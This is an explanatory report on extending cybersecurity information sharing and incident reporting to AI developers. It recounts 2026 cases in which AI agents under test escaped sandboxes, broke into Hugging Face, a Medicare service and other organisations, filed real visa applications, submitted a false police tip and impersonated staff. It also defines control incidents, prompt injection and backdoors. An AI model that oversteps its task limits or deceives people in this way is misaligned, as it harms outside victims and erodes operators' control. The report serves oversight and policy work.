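# Cybersecurity collaboration as a basis for AI incident sharing between governments and developers

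## How cybersecurity information is shared, and why AI developers were brought in

Cybersecurity information sharing is the exchange of knowledge about attacks on computers, and the flaws that make them possible, among the companies and governments that defend against them. In the United States it became organised in the late 1990s, and it has since developed its own membership bodies, confidentiality labels, report forms and legal protections. Governments now want to use these arrangements to hear from the companies that train advanced AI models when something goes wrong with a model. The AI system may have been attacked, or an AI agent, a model that can act on computers by itself, may have done the damage. How well the arrangements can handle both kinds of report is an open question, and the answer varies among them.

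The basic unit is the cybersecurity incident. Under the US definition, which NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) restates, it is an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that breaks or threatens to break the law or the system's security rules. In plainer words, someone reads data they should not, alters it, or stops its owner from using it. (NIST is the US standards institute, NSA the signals intelligence agency, and CISA the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian body that collects reports of attacks and warns other organisations.)

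### The path of an ordinary report

*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a NIST handbook, describes a typical case. For several months, a foreign government sends emails with a malicious attachment to companies in one industry. When an employee opens the attachment, it exploits a software flaw and installs malware that contacts a server the attackers control, fetches further instructions and copies files out.

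A company may first notice an attack when one of its machines connects to an address nobody recognises. Its incident response team cuts the machine off, works out what has left the network, and collects traces of the attack. A trace that would help others recognise the same attack is called a threat indicator. Examples include the sender's email address, the internet address of the attackers' server, and the hash of the malicious file (a short string computed from the file that identifies it). The team also records the attackers' habits, known as tactics, techniques and procedures. These often stay useful for longer, since an attacker can rent a new server in minutes.

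In the handbook's example, the team posts all this to its industry's forum. Another member with better analysts takes the malicious file apart, learns more about the attackers' servers and posts its findings to the forum. The other members can then load the indicators into their mail filters and firewalls. The aim is for "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase that Johnson and colleagues credit to Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit.

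Such a forum often belongs to an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). A presidential directive of May 1998 authorised each critical infrastructure sector to set one up, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight — What Is an ISAC?*. Financial services, information technology, electricity and water set theirs up first, and most ISACs are private non-profits funded by members' fees, according to MITRE (2017), a non-profit that does research for the US government. The National Council of ISACs, formed in 2003, now has 28 member organisations. The members' operations centres hold daily and weekly calls, so a warning from banks can reach power companies. Because members govern ISACs, a company that posts to its ISAC is sharing information with its peers, including competitors, but not necessarily with the government.

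A national cyber agency can compare reports across industries and reach organisations that don't belong to any forum. In another of the handbook's cases, US government responders learn from several independent sources that one foreign group is attacking mostly aviation companies. They send those companies indicators. Some of the companies find the attackers in their own networks and send back new indicators, which the responders pass on after removing the names. CISA revised its incident form in November 2026 to help analysts spot attacks that might be linked and decide which reports to treat first, according to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026).

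Both of the handbook's cases are illustrations, but there is a documented case involving the aircraft maker Boeing. In 2023, criminals who worked with the LockBit ransomware gang got into Boeing's parts and distribution business through Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used network equipment that let an intruder take over a logged-in user's session without a password. Boeing voluntarily gave the government the indicators and methods it had seen. On 21 November, CISA, the FBI, MS-ISAC (the sharing centre for US state and local governments) and Australia's ACSC published a warning, *#StopRansomware* (2023), which combined Boeing's material with what the FBI and ACSC had gathered. The agencies graded many of the indicators by how strongly they pointed to LockBit, since some were remote-support tools that honest staff also use.

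According to MeriTalk, Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, told reporters that Boeing's data had helped the agency give guidance "to protect thousands of other organizations around the world". His figure describes the warning's reach, and nobody has counted the attacks it stopped. Citrix had already disclosed the flaw on 10 October, six weeks before the warning, so Boeing's contribution was an account of how one gang was using it. Other defenders could then search their own networks for signs of the same activity.

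At every hand-off somebody has to decide how far the information may travel, and the Traffic Light Protocol settles this with a label. The protocol dates from 1999, when a British government centre established it, and Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates* recounts how FIRST, an international association of response teams, took over its standardisation in 2015. The current version, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, works as follows:

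- Red information stays with the individual recipients, for instance the people in the meeting.
- Amber allows a recipient to tell colleagues and clients who need to know. A stricter variant, amber+strict, stops at the recipient's own organisation.
- Green opens the information to the wider professional community, but not to public channels.
- Clear sets no limit. The Boeing warning carried this label.

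The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows must get the sender's permission. These rules are not legally binding, as CISA notes in *Traffic Light Protocol Moving to Version 2.0* (2022), and FIRST does not intend the labels to affect freedom-of-information laws. Recipients follow the rules mostly because those who break them can expect to receive less information in the future.

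### Sharing, reporting and response

At a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body of companies that train advanced AI models, distinguished between the ways a company tells outsiders about an attack, all of which people often call "sharing". The table follows the definitions in FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

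| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Two-way or many-way | One-way, usually from company to authority | Two-way or many-way |
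| Main actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Boeing's engineers were doing incident response when they dealt with the intruders, and Boeing was sharing information when it gave CISA the indicators. If a law had required the company to notify an authority within a fixed number of hours, that notice would have been incident reporting, even if it contained the same facts. Reporting differs from sharing in who may demand the information and what they may do with it afterwards.

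Reporting duties can discourage voluntary information sharing. FMF warned against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger such duties. If telling a peer about a suspicious event could start a legal reporting deadline, a cautious lawyer would advise engineers not to do it. FMF also objected to deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and to treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond. Its members are among the companies that would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in longer deadlines.

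*Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) cites a US government count of 22 federal agencies with cyber reporting requirements, 13 separate forms and 10 websites, with only three agencies willing to accept another's form. Healey thinks attempts to harmonise these rules will fail until governments decide what each report is for, because its purpose should determine its deadline and contents. For example, an agency needs a few technical facts within hours to warn the next target, but it can wait for the long account it needs to understand why the defences failed.

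### Why companies stay silent

Boeing was unusually open about its ransomware incident. The Stack's *Boeing shares ransomware incident TTPs as Citrix Bleed attacks ramp up* called the company's consent to publication "a landmark move for a company of this scale".

Johnson and colleagues explain why some organisations are reluctant to share. Security logs can reveal a company's defences to attackers, who then change their methods or pick another target. A leak of personal or confidential data can lead to lawsuits, financial loss and reputational damage. Premature disclosure can disrupt a police investigation. Executives and lawyers therefore limit what technical staff may share. These limits are often justified, but arbitrary ones delay the information or remove the detail that made it useful. A company can ask for anonymity to protect its reputation, but recipients trust an unknown source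 less and cannot tell whether two warnings come from two victims or one.

The protections that Congress wrote into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reflect the same fears. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), a company that shares threat indicators in the prescribed way does not waive legal privilege, which matters in a lawsuit, and its proprietary information stays protected from competitors. The public cannot obtain the material through freedom-of-information requests, and regulators may not use it for enforcement.

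AI developers have the same worries, perhaps more acutely. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report on an AI failure may record what broke, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Plaintiffs and prosecutors want the same details as people trying to prevent the next failure.

In return, a company that takes part gets earlier warning, other people's analysis and sometimes direct help from government. Johnson and colleagues argue for sharing with the example of an invented retailer that does not take part. Thieves steal millions of card numbers from it, and the theft goes unnoticed for weeks, until the card companies trace a wave of fraud to its shops. The retailer tells its customers but does not explain how the thieves got in, and the same method then works on several other retailers. The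 example is plausible, but it also shows a weakness in the arrangement. An explanation from the first retailer would mainly have helped its rivals, while the retailer itself would have borne the legal risk. A company can also receive warnings without giving any, and according to the handbook, many organisations only consume indicators.

### Why governments turned to this machinery for AI

AI first entered the system as something to protect. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook that invited AI developers to send it details of attacks on AI systems through its existing partnership with industry. That July the White House's AI Action Plan went further and called for AI to become part of "existing incident response doctrine", rather than for a separate system. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, presented this passage to the NIST workshop in May 2026.

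Raunak and Cihon, both of NIST, proposed two categories. In the first, AI is the object of an attack: someone steals a model, poisons its training data, or plants text that hijacks its behaviour. In the second, AI is the subject, and harm comes from misuse or malfunction. Their examples of misuse include state hackers running operations through accounts with an AI provider. Their colleague Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, described AI's roles in an attack as victim, deceiver or force-multiplier, up to and including a system that carries out an attacker's campaign autonomously. A hostile human is ultimately behind all of these attacks. Under malfunction, Raunak and Cihon listed false answers, gaming of test scores, flattery that feeds a user's delusions, and breakdowns in critical settings, but not an agent that breaks into another company's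 network on its own.

Two months later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. By October, a White House task force was telling developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately. NIST, NSA and CISA had also published their voluntary practices for such incidents, which refer throughout to NIST's existing cybersecurity framework.

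Cybersecurity was a practical place to start because the agencies already had forms, contacts and people who could read a technical report. Also, when an AI agent breaks into someone else's computers, the owner has suffered an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whoever or whatever caused it. But NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November on the May meeting, still lists the sharing of incident information among the tasks ahead. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's current term for advanced AI.

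### Where the cyber exchange assumes an outside attacker

Some parts of the system for sharing cybersecurity information apply whatever the cause of the harm. The Traffic Light Protocol governs who may read a message, regardless of its content. The legal definition of a cybersecurity incident is broad enough to include an insider's breach of security rules. Other parts of the system make sense only if there is an adversary outside the reporting company.

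Threat indicators, the clearest example, are worth sharing because attackers reuse their servers, files and habits on later victims. If the intruder is a developer's own agent, the suspicious address may belong to the developer, and blocking it protects nobody once the developer has shut the agent down. Another developer would want to know what task the agent had, which controls were in place and how it got past them, but a firewall rule can't include that information.

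The paperwork also tends to be written with an attacker in mind. CISA's 2025 checklist for AI incidents has a section headed "Attribution and malicious actor profile", with entries for the attacker's identity, tools and attempts to cover their tracks. Cases can also end with action against the attacker. In a hypothetical case described by Johnson and colleagues, a group of activists floods companies' websites with traffic, and the police seize the group's servers and identify some of its members. A sharing community's handling rules may also forbid members to probe a suspect website in case the attacker notices.

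The most basic assumption in cybersecurity sharing is that the company with the information is the injured party. This is normally true, which is why Goldstein could simply say that Boeing "did the right thing." NIST, NSA and CISA note that the AI system is the source of the problem in what they call a control incident, whereas a system or information is the target in a cybersecurity incident. A developer that reports a control incident is therefore reporting on itself, possibly to the agency that will judge its conduct, and the people whose systems its agent entered may not know about the incident until the developer tells them.

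## The incidents of 2026 and who was told

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several smaller organisations disclosed that AI agents had taken actions on outsiders' computers during training or testing. No US federal law clearly requires a company to report such an event (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). The developers therefore mostly decided for themselves whom to tell, when and how.

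Public argument about these cases tends to conflate several delays. Hoefer suggests timing each one separately, and five times are useful here: when the agent acted, when the developer noticed, and when the victim, a government and the public each found out.

### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model for internal use only, could attack computer systems. It ran both as agents in an environment that should have had no internet access, with some safeguards turned off so that the results would show the models' real abilities. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face as a by-product of trying to solve the test. The research model took most of these actions.

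Fortune (2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 9–13 July. The company detected it within days and published a notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. It had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several credentials, which its services use to identify themselves. It could tell that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. It had also reported the attack to the police, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026).

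OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face breach almost by accident. After an internal investigation, its staff asked for some credentials to be revoked and were told they already had been, because the intruder had used them on Hugging Face. The programmer Simon Willison describes this in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. OpenAI named its models as the source on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's notice. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent. It was unclear whether the company would withdraw its police complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

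Hugging Face had done roughly what Boeing did in 2023. It found an intruder, contained the damage and told others, without needing to know that the intruder was a test gone wrong. OpenAI had less practice in its own role. Willison's timeline also records an earlier warning. On 4 July, agents that had compromised one of OpenAI's internal software services overloaded it and caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the flaw and revoked the stolen credentials, and the attack on Hugging Face began five days later. The outage had no outside victim, and the public heard about it only in August.

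OpenAI published the full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August, alongside an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group. OpenAI also reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, which has since opened an inquiry. OpenAI posts later findings in monthly entries on a public page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

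### Australia's Medicare portal

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to review its older records of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By 12 August, its security team had documented a break-in at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

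The break-in happened on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had trouble finding the figure, gained non-public access to a Medicare statistics service and kept looking there. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the company's account, in which the model ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but did not reach individual patients' records.

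On 10 September, 84 days after the break-in and 29 days after documenting it, OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to the address Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff check that inbox once a day, and they reached the message on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. On Monday they began testing whether the flaw was real. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed it and told the Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for national cyber defence. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.

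The agency caused some of this delay itself, but the form of the message probably contributed. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and emailed the address an outside researcher would use. That fits coordinated disclosure, the practice of privately telling a system's owner about a flaw before publishing it. Services Australia responded as agencies do to such reports, by checking that the flaw existed. But OpenAI's model had already used the flaw to get in. The warning would probably have travelled faster if OpenAI had presented the matter as a break-in and also told the national cyber agency.

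OpenAI said it waited so it could give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. But the wait did not produce a reliable first notice. The September email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, while the statement Gibson reproduces, issued 18 days later, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The same review had also found activity at three other Australian bodies. At one of them, the Victorian health department, agents used an exposed access key to query a reporting system. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of the information should have been accessible, since that depended on the owner's access policies. A developer can't settle such a question by investigating alone for longer, because it has to ask the owner.

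OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted to Australian lawmakers on 6 October that the company had botched its handling of the breach, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI had access to more senior people than those who read a public inbox. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met its chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and said Altman did not mention the breach.

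The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. AI developers will have to alert the government quickly to hacks and other serious incidents, and a new regulator will be able to impose large fines. The review calls for reports both when someone hacks an AI company's systems and when those systems act in ways they were not built to, so an agent's own break-in would count. None of this is in force yet, and the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

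Tony Burke, the minister for cyber security, gave a reason to act quickly when he said AI had cut the time needed to exploit a software flaw from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Even if his figure is only roughly right, it makes OpenAI's delay look worse. The flaw in the Medicare portal was still there when Services Australia tested for it in mid-September. By then OpenAI had known for a month about a way in that other attackers might also have found.

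### Cases that came to light through outside testers

In May, Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. The exercise involved a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and the model had internet access it wasn't supposed to have. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini stopped once it recognised that it had reached real companies.

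Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. Google's security team contacted the three companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. The public learned of the incidents nearly two months after Irregular's notice, on 18 September, when Google confirmed them after reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. Fischer and Presta say Google spoke only because the newspaper had asked for comment.

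Google told the victims, which was the most urgent step. But an Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the same security issues had led to similar incidents with other developers' models. Faults at one supplier had thus affected several competing developers, and Irregular was better placed than any of them to see the pattern. Its notice in July partly served the purpose that an ISAC serves for banks or power companies. But the notice was private and did not reach other evaluation firms, which might have been making the same mistakes.

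Anthropic's cases show that detecting incidents can take extensive searching. On 30 July the company disclosed three break-ins by its Claude models, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test. The scan missed some transcripts, and in August staff collecting material to share with METR found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. Anthropic had notified everyone affected by 9 September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

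Governments run such tests too. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported on its own trial of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went outside the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. AISI had first-hand knowledge of the incident, and Anthropic depended on AISI for the facts.

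### Visa applications and a false murder tip

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers milder behaviour. In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

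The other case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, it filled in the police tip form and claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page gave none. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or buying anything, but did not mention submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

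The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes Anthropic as taking two months to report it. But according to Hoefer, Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the police in early October, so almost all of the delay came before anyone at the company knew there was something to report.

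The department and the police could not easily have found the cause themselves. They had received odd submissions through forms that anyone can use, and the evidence that an AI model had written them was in Anthropic's files. Hugging Face, by contrast, had an intruder on its network to trace.

Anthropic and the police also judged the harm differently. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than its models' earlier break-ins. The police replied that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", a phrase quoted in the headline of Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If the developer alone decides what is serious enough to report, the police's view may never be considered.

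### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

The most open exchange of the year involved two small organisations. In October Trajectory Labs, an evaluation firm, gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, tried to find a way in, and posed as Epoch staff. Trajectory moved them to a local copy of the site, but they went back to the real one twice. Both organisations published accounts on 13 November, which Neely (2026) describes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*.

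Trajectory wrote about its own failures, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators should, at minimum, get consent from a system's owners before testing, monitor the test while it runs, and report fully afterwards.

Neely thinks both organisations were candid because each could be certain the other would publish. He admits that two reports are little evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. The Gemini case suggests a limit to his explanation. Google had contacted the companies its model broke into, but the public learned of the break-ins from a newspaper. A victim may want to keep an incident quiet as much as the developer does, especially if publicity would reveal that its passwords were weak.

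### The five clocks

The table sets the main cases side by side. A dash marks a gap in the dates.

| Incident | Agent acted | Developer or tester knew | Victim knew | Government knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 9–13 July | By 21 July | Within days, by its own detection; source known by 21 July | Police by 16 July, from the victim; EU AI Office, — | 16 July from the victim, 21 July from OpenAI |
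| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Email 10 September, read 11 September | National cyber agency 15 September; prime minister's office nine days after the email | By 24 September |
| Gemini, three companies | May | Google told in late July | By 18 September | — | 18 September |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version), one break-in | January | August | By 9 September | — | 9 September |
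| Claude, 20 visa applications | May and August | — | By 9 October | The victim was a federal department | 9 October |
| Claude, police tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October | The victim was a city police force; White House by 9 October | 9 October |
| Agents under test by Trajectory Labs, Epoch AI | October | — | — | — | 13 November |

Detection was often the longest delay. It took up to 55 days in the Medicare case, about ten weeks for the police tip and more than six months for the January break-in. Most reporting deadlines would not shorten this delay, because they start when a company discovers an incident. If OpenAI had been required to notify within three days of discovery, Services Australia would have received its email around 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still eight weeks after the break-in.

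Developers could have detected at least some of the incidents sooner. The evidence was already in their records, and several of the discoveries came in the weeks after Hugging Face's notice gave companies a reason to look. OpenAI also concluded that the system-level guardrails on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but it had not been running them on the internal tests. Requiring developers to monitor agents during testing might therefore speed up notices more than a shorter deadline would.

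The developer was not always the first to know. Hugging Face found its intruder before OpenAI understood whose it was, Google learned of its incident from Irregular, and AISI observed Mythos 5 in its own tests. A reporting system that accepts notices only from developers would miss some of the earliest warnings. A system that also accepts reports from victims would need a way to match an unknown attacker in one report with a developer's missing agent in another. In July, that match came about by chance, through a request about credentials.

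There was also no single place to send these notices. Hugging Face went to the police, OpenAI wrote to a public inbox in one case and to the EU's AI Office in another, and Google contacted companies directly. Anthropic's October cases involved federal, state and local agencies, so it notified each separately and also briefed the White House.

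## What counts as an AI incident

In 2026 AI developers had no agreed test for which events to report. US law has such a test for cybersecurity, and it already covers many of the things that can go wrong with an AI system. In October three US agencies added a definition for events in which the AI system itself operates outside its limits.

### The cybersecurity definition, element by element

The test for an incident comes from a 2014 law on the security of federal agencies' computers, and NIST uses it in its general guide to incident response. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), an event can qualify by endangering information or a computer system, or by breaking certain rules.

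The danger test has four elements:

- There must be an "occurrence". The law requires no attacker and no motive, so a clerk's mistake can qualify, and so can an AI agent's action.
- The occurrence must "actually or imminently" put something in jeopardy. Nobody has to suffer a loss. If an intruder holds a stolen password and is about to use it, that is enough.
- It must do so "without lawful authority". This exempts a security firm that breaks into a client's network with the client's permission. An agent has no more authority than its operator can give it. OpenAI could let its models attack a test network, but it could not let them attack Hugging Face.
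- The danger must be to the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or of an information system.

The properties in the last element are old, but they fit AI better than one might expect. Confidentiality includes the protection of proprietary information, which covers a model's weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model. Integrity means protection against improper changes, so it covers tampering with training data. Availability means timely and reliable access, which OpenAI's agents disrupted on 4 July when they overloaded one of the company's internal services. Integrity also includes authenticity, and one could argue that Claude's false murder tip damaged the authenticity of police records. But anyone could fill in that form, and few people would call a false tip from a member of the public a cybersecurity incident.

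The rule-breaking test is much looser. An event qualifies if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies (an organisation's rules on what people may do with its systems). No information has to be in danger. This probably causes little trouble inside a federal agency, where the rules are mostly the agency's own. But if an AI developer whose terms of use forbade fraud applied the test to its customers, every scam email a customer wrote with its chatbot would be a cybersecurity incident.

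Officials had adapted the wording to AI before October. CISA's 2025 playbook keeps the danger test but applies it to an AI system, any other system that the AI system enables or creates, and the information stored on them. Raunak and Cihon used this as their working definition of an attack on AI. The definition covers the theft of a model but does not easily cover the Medicare break-in, because the Medicare service was neither an AI system nor the product of one. A 2015 definition in NIST's online glossary suits that case better, because it covers actions taken through a computer system or network that have an actual or potential adverse effect on a system or its information.

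### Control incidents

In May, Raunak and Cihon used a broad working definition that covered any incident, other than an attack on AI, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. The October definition, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is narrower and does not depend on harm. It defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". It counts only limits that the operator imposed to set the scope of the task or to keep humans in charge of it.

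The definition covers only agents, so it mostly excludes cases where a chatbot gives a false answer or flatters a user's delusions, although Raunak and Cihon had listed both as malfunctions.

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent's action. If a hacker hides instructions on a web page for an agent to send out private files, the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed. They treat misbehavior caused by a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone built into the model for that purpose, the same way. In both cases a hostile human chose the action, and existing cybersecurity practice is designed to find that person's methods.

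The limits can be implicit because no operator can list everything an agent should not do. Claude's instructions on the Philadelphia page did not mention forms, but Anthropic could hardly have argued that false witness statements were therefore within the task. But an outsider cannot easily check an implicit limit, since the main evidence for it is the operator's own account of what it meant.

A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company, so the 4 July outage at OpenAI would qualify. A press release from the NSA (2026) instead describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A developer that relied on this summary might leave the outage out. The summary also refers to the user's intent instead of the operator's limits, and the two can conflict. For example, a customer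 might ask a shop's AI agent, in good faith, for a refund that the shop has forbidden it to give. If the agent pays, it has done what the user intended, but the payment is uninstructed under the document's own wording because neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to make it.

A footnote to this definition distinguishes the AI system as source from the system or information as target. The control definition depends on an event's source and the cybersecurity definition on its target, so a single event can meet both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's network. The agencies also list control incidents that may have no target in this sense, such as an agent that moves physical machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without authorisation.

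Earlier schemes tended to sort events into two categories. In 2021, In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, divided AI incidents into intentional ones, such as data poisoning, and unintentional ones, such as unauthorised decisions (reproduced in In-Q-Tel slides, 2026). The Hugging Face breach would be unintentional under that scheme, although the company had to respond as it would to any intruder.

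### Eight events under both definitions

The table applies the two definitions to some real and some invented events.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers steal a model's weights | Yes | No | They breached confidentiality, and no agent acted |
| Text on a web page makes an agent send out a customer's files (a prompt injection) | Yes | No | An attacker directed the agent |
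| A saboteur alters a developer's training data | Yes | No | The saboteur damaged the data's integrity |
| A criminal uses a model to attack a bank | Yes, for the bank | No | The criminal directed the model |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | The agents left their test environment unprompted and entered someone else's systems |
| Claude files 20 real visa applications | Doubtful | Yes, if "significant" | It left the practice form, but nobody compromised the department's systems |
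| An agent makes a payment its operator has not authorised | Not usually | Yes, if "significant" | It exceeded its task without endangering information |
| A chatbot encourages a user's delusions | No | No | No system was in danger, and no agent exceeded its task |

Small changes in the facts can move an event from one class to another. If an agent copied its own weights to an outside server without instruction, the theft would be both kinds of incident. Poisoned data is harder to classify when the saboteur never enters the developer's systems. Someone might post misleading text on their own website and wait for the developer to collect it. They had the right to edit that site, so it is unclear whether they acted "without lawful authority". If the data was bad by accident, nobody directed the resulting behaviour, so it could be a control incident.

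In the bank case, the bank has suffered a cybersecurity incident, but the developer may hold the best evidence, such as the account the criminal used and what they asked the model to do. The developer's own systems were not in danger, so it has an incident only under the loose rule-breaking test, which counts the customer's violation of its acceptable use policy. In May Raunak and Cihon planned separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety. NIST's November bulletin still lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as something to clarify.

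Hoefer thinks the visa applications closely resemble the control incidents the agencies describe, and the only real doubt is whether they were "significant". It is less clear whether they were also a cybersecurity incident. The State Department's systems were not in danger, but a false application might break the law or the website's rules, in which case the rule-breaking test would apply.

The same problem affects control incidents in general. Each one breaches the operator's limits, and some of those limits will be security policies. When an agent breaks a security policy, the event meets the rule-breaking test, so it is also a cybersecurity incident if the definition is read literally. The agencies are right that the two classes differ, but they overlap more than the footnote suggests. A company whose contract or legal duty uses the 2014 definition should not assume that a control incident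 falls outside it.

### Reckless instructions, mixed causes and tests

Operators often give agents a goal and leave the method open. Trajectory Labs' order never to give up was reckless, but it did not tell the agents to pose as Epoch AI staff. "Uninstructed" refers to the particular action, so this is better read as a control incident. If a reckless order counted as an instruction for whatever the agents then did, the most careless operators would have the fewest incidents to report. But if an operator told an agent to use other people's systems if necessary, a break-in would be the operator's own hacking.

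Anthropic's four break-ins are harder to classify. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the systems it entered were real. The operator had asked for an attack, but not on those victims. The agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error", which suggests that an event still counts as a control incident when a tester's mistake contributed to it.

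Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and the one at AISI to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the company's models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A form with room for only one cause would omit part of that explanation. It would be more useful to request the agent's exact instructions and what the operator had told it about its surroundings.

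An attack can also combine the attacker's instructions with the agent's own choices. Suppose a criminal uses a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and orders an agent to copy one company's customer list. The agent does so, but also breaks into a supplier that the criminal never mentioned. The agencies say only that instructed actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, which allows for mixed events. The simplest solution is to judge each action separately. Defenders need to know the methods the criminal used to steal the list, and other developers need to know that the agent broke into the supplier without being told to.

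Investigators may not be able to separate the two quickly. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, told the NIST workshop that it is hard to infer the causes of an AI system's behaviour from what people can observe. The victim has even less evidence. Hugging Face could apply the cybersecurity definition at once, but applying the control definition required OpenAI's records, because Hugging Face's own logs could not show whether a person had ordered the attack. A first notice should therefore not have to wait until someone has established that the agent acted without instructions.

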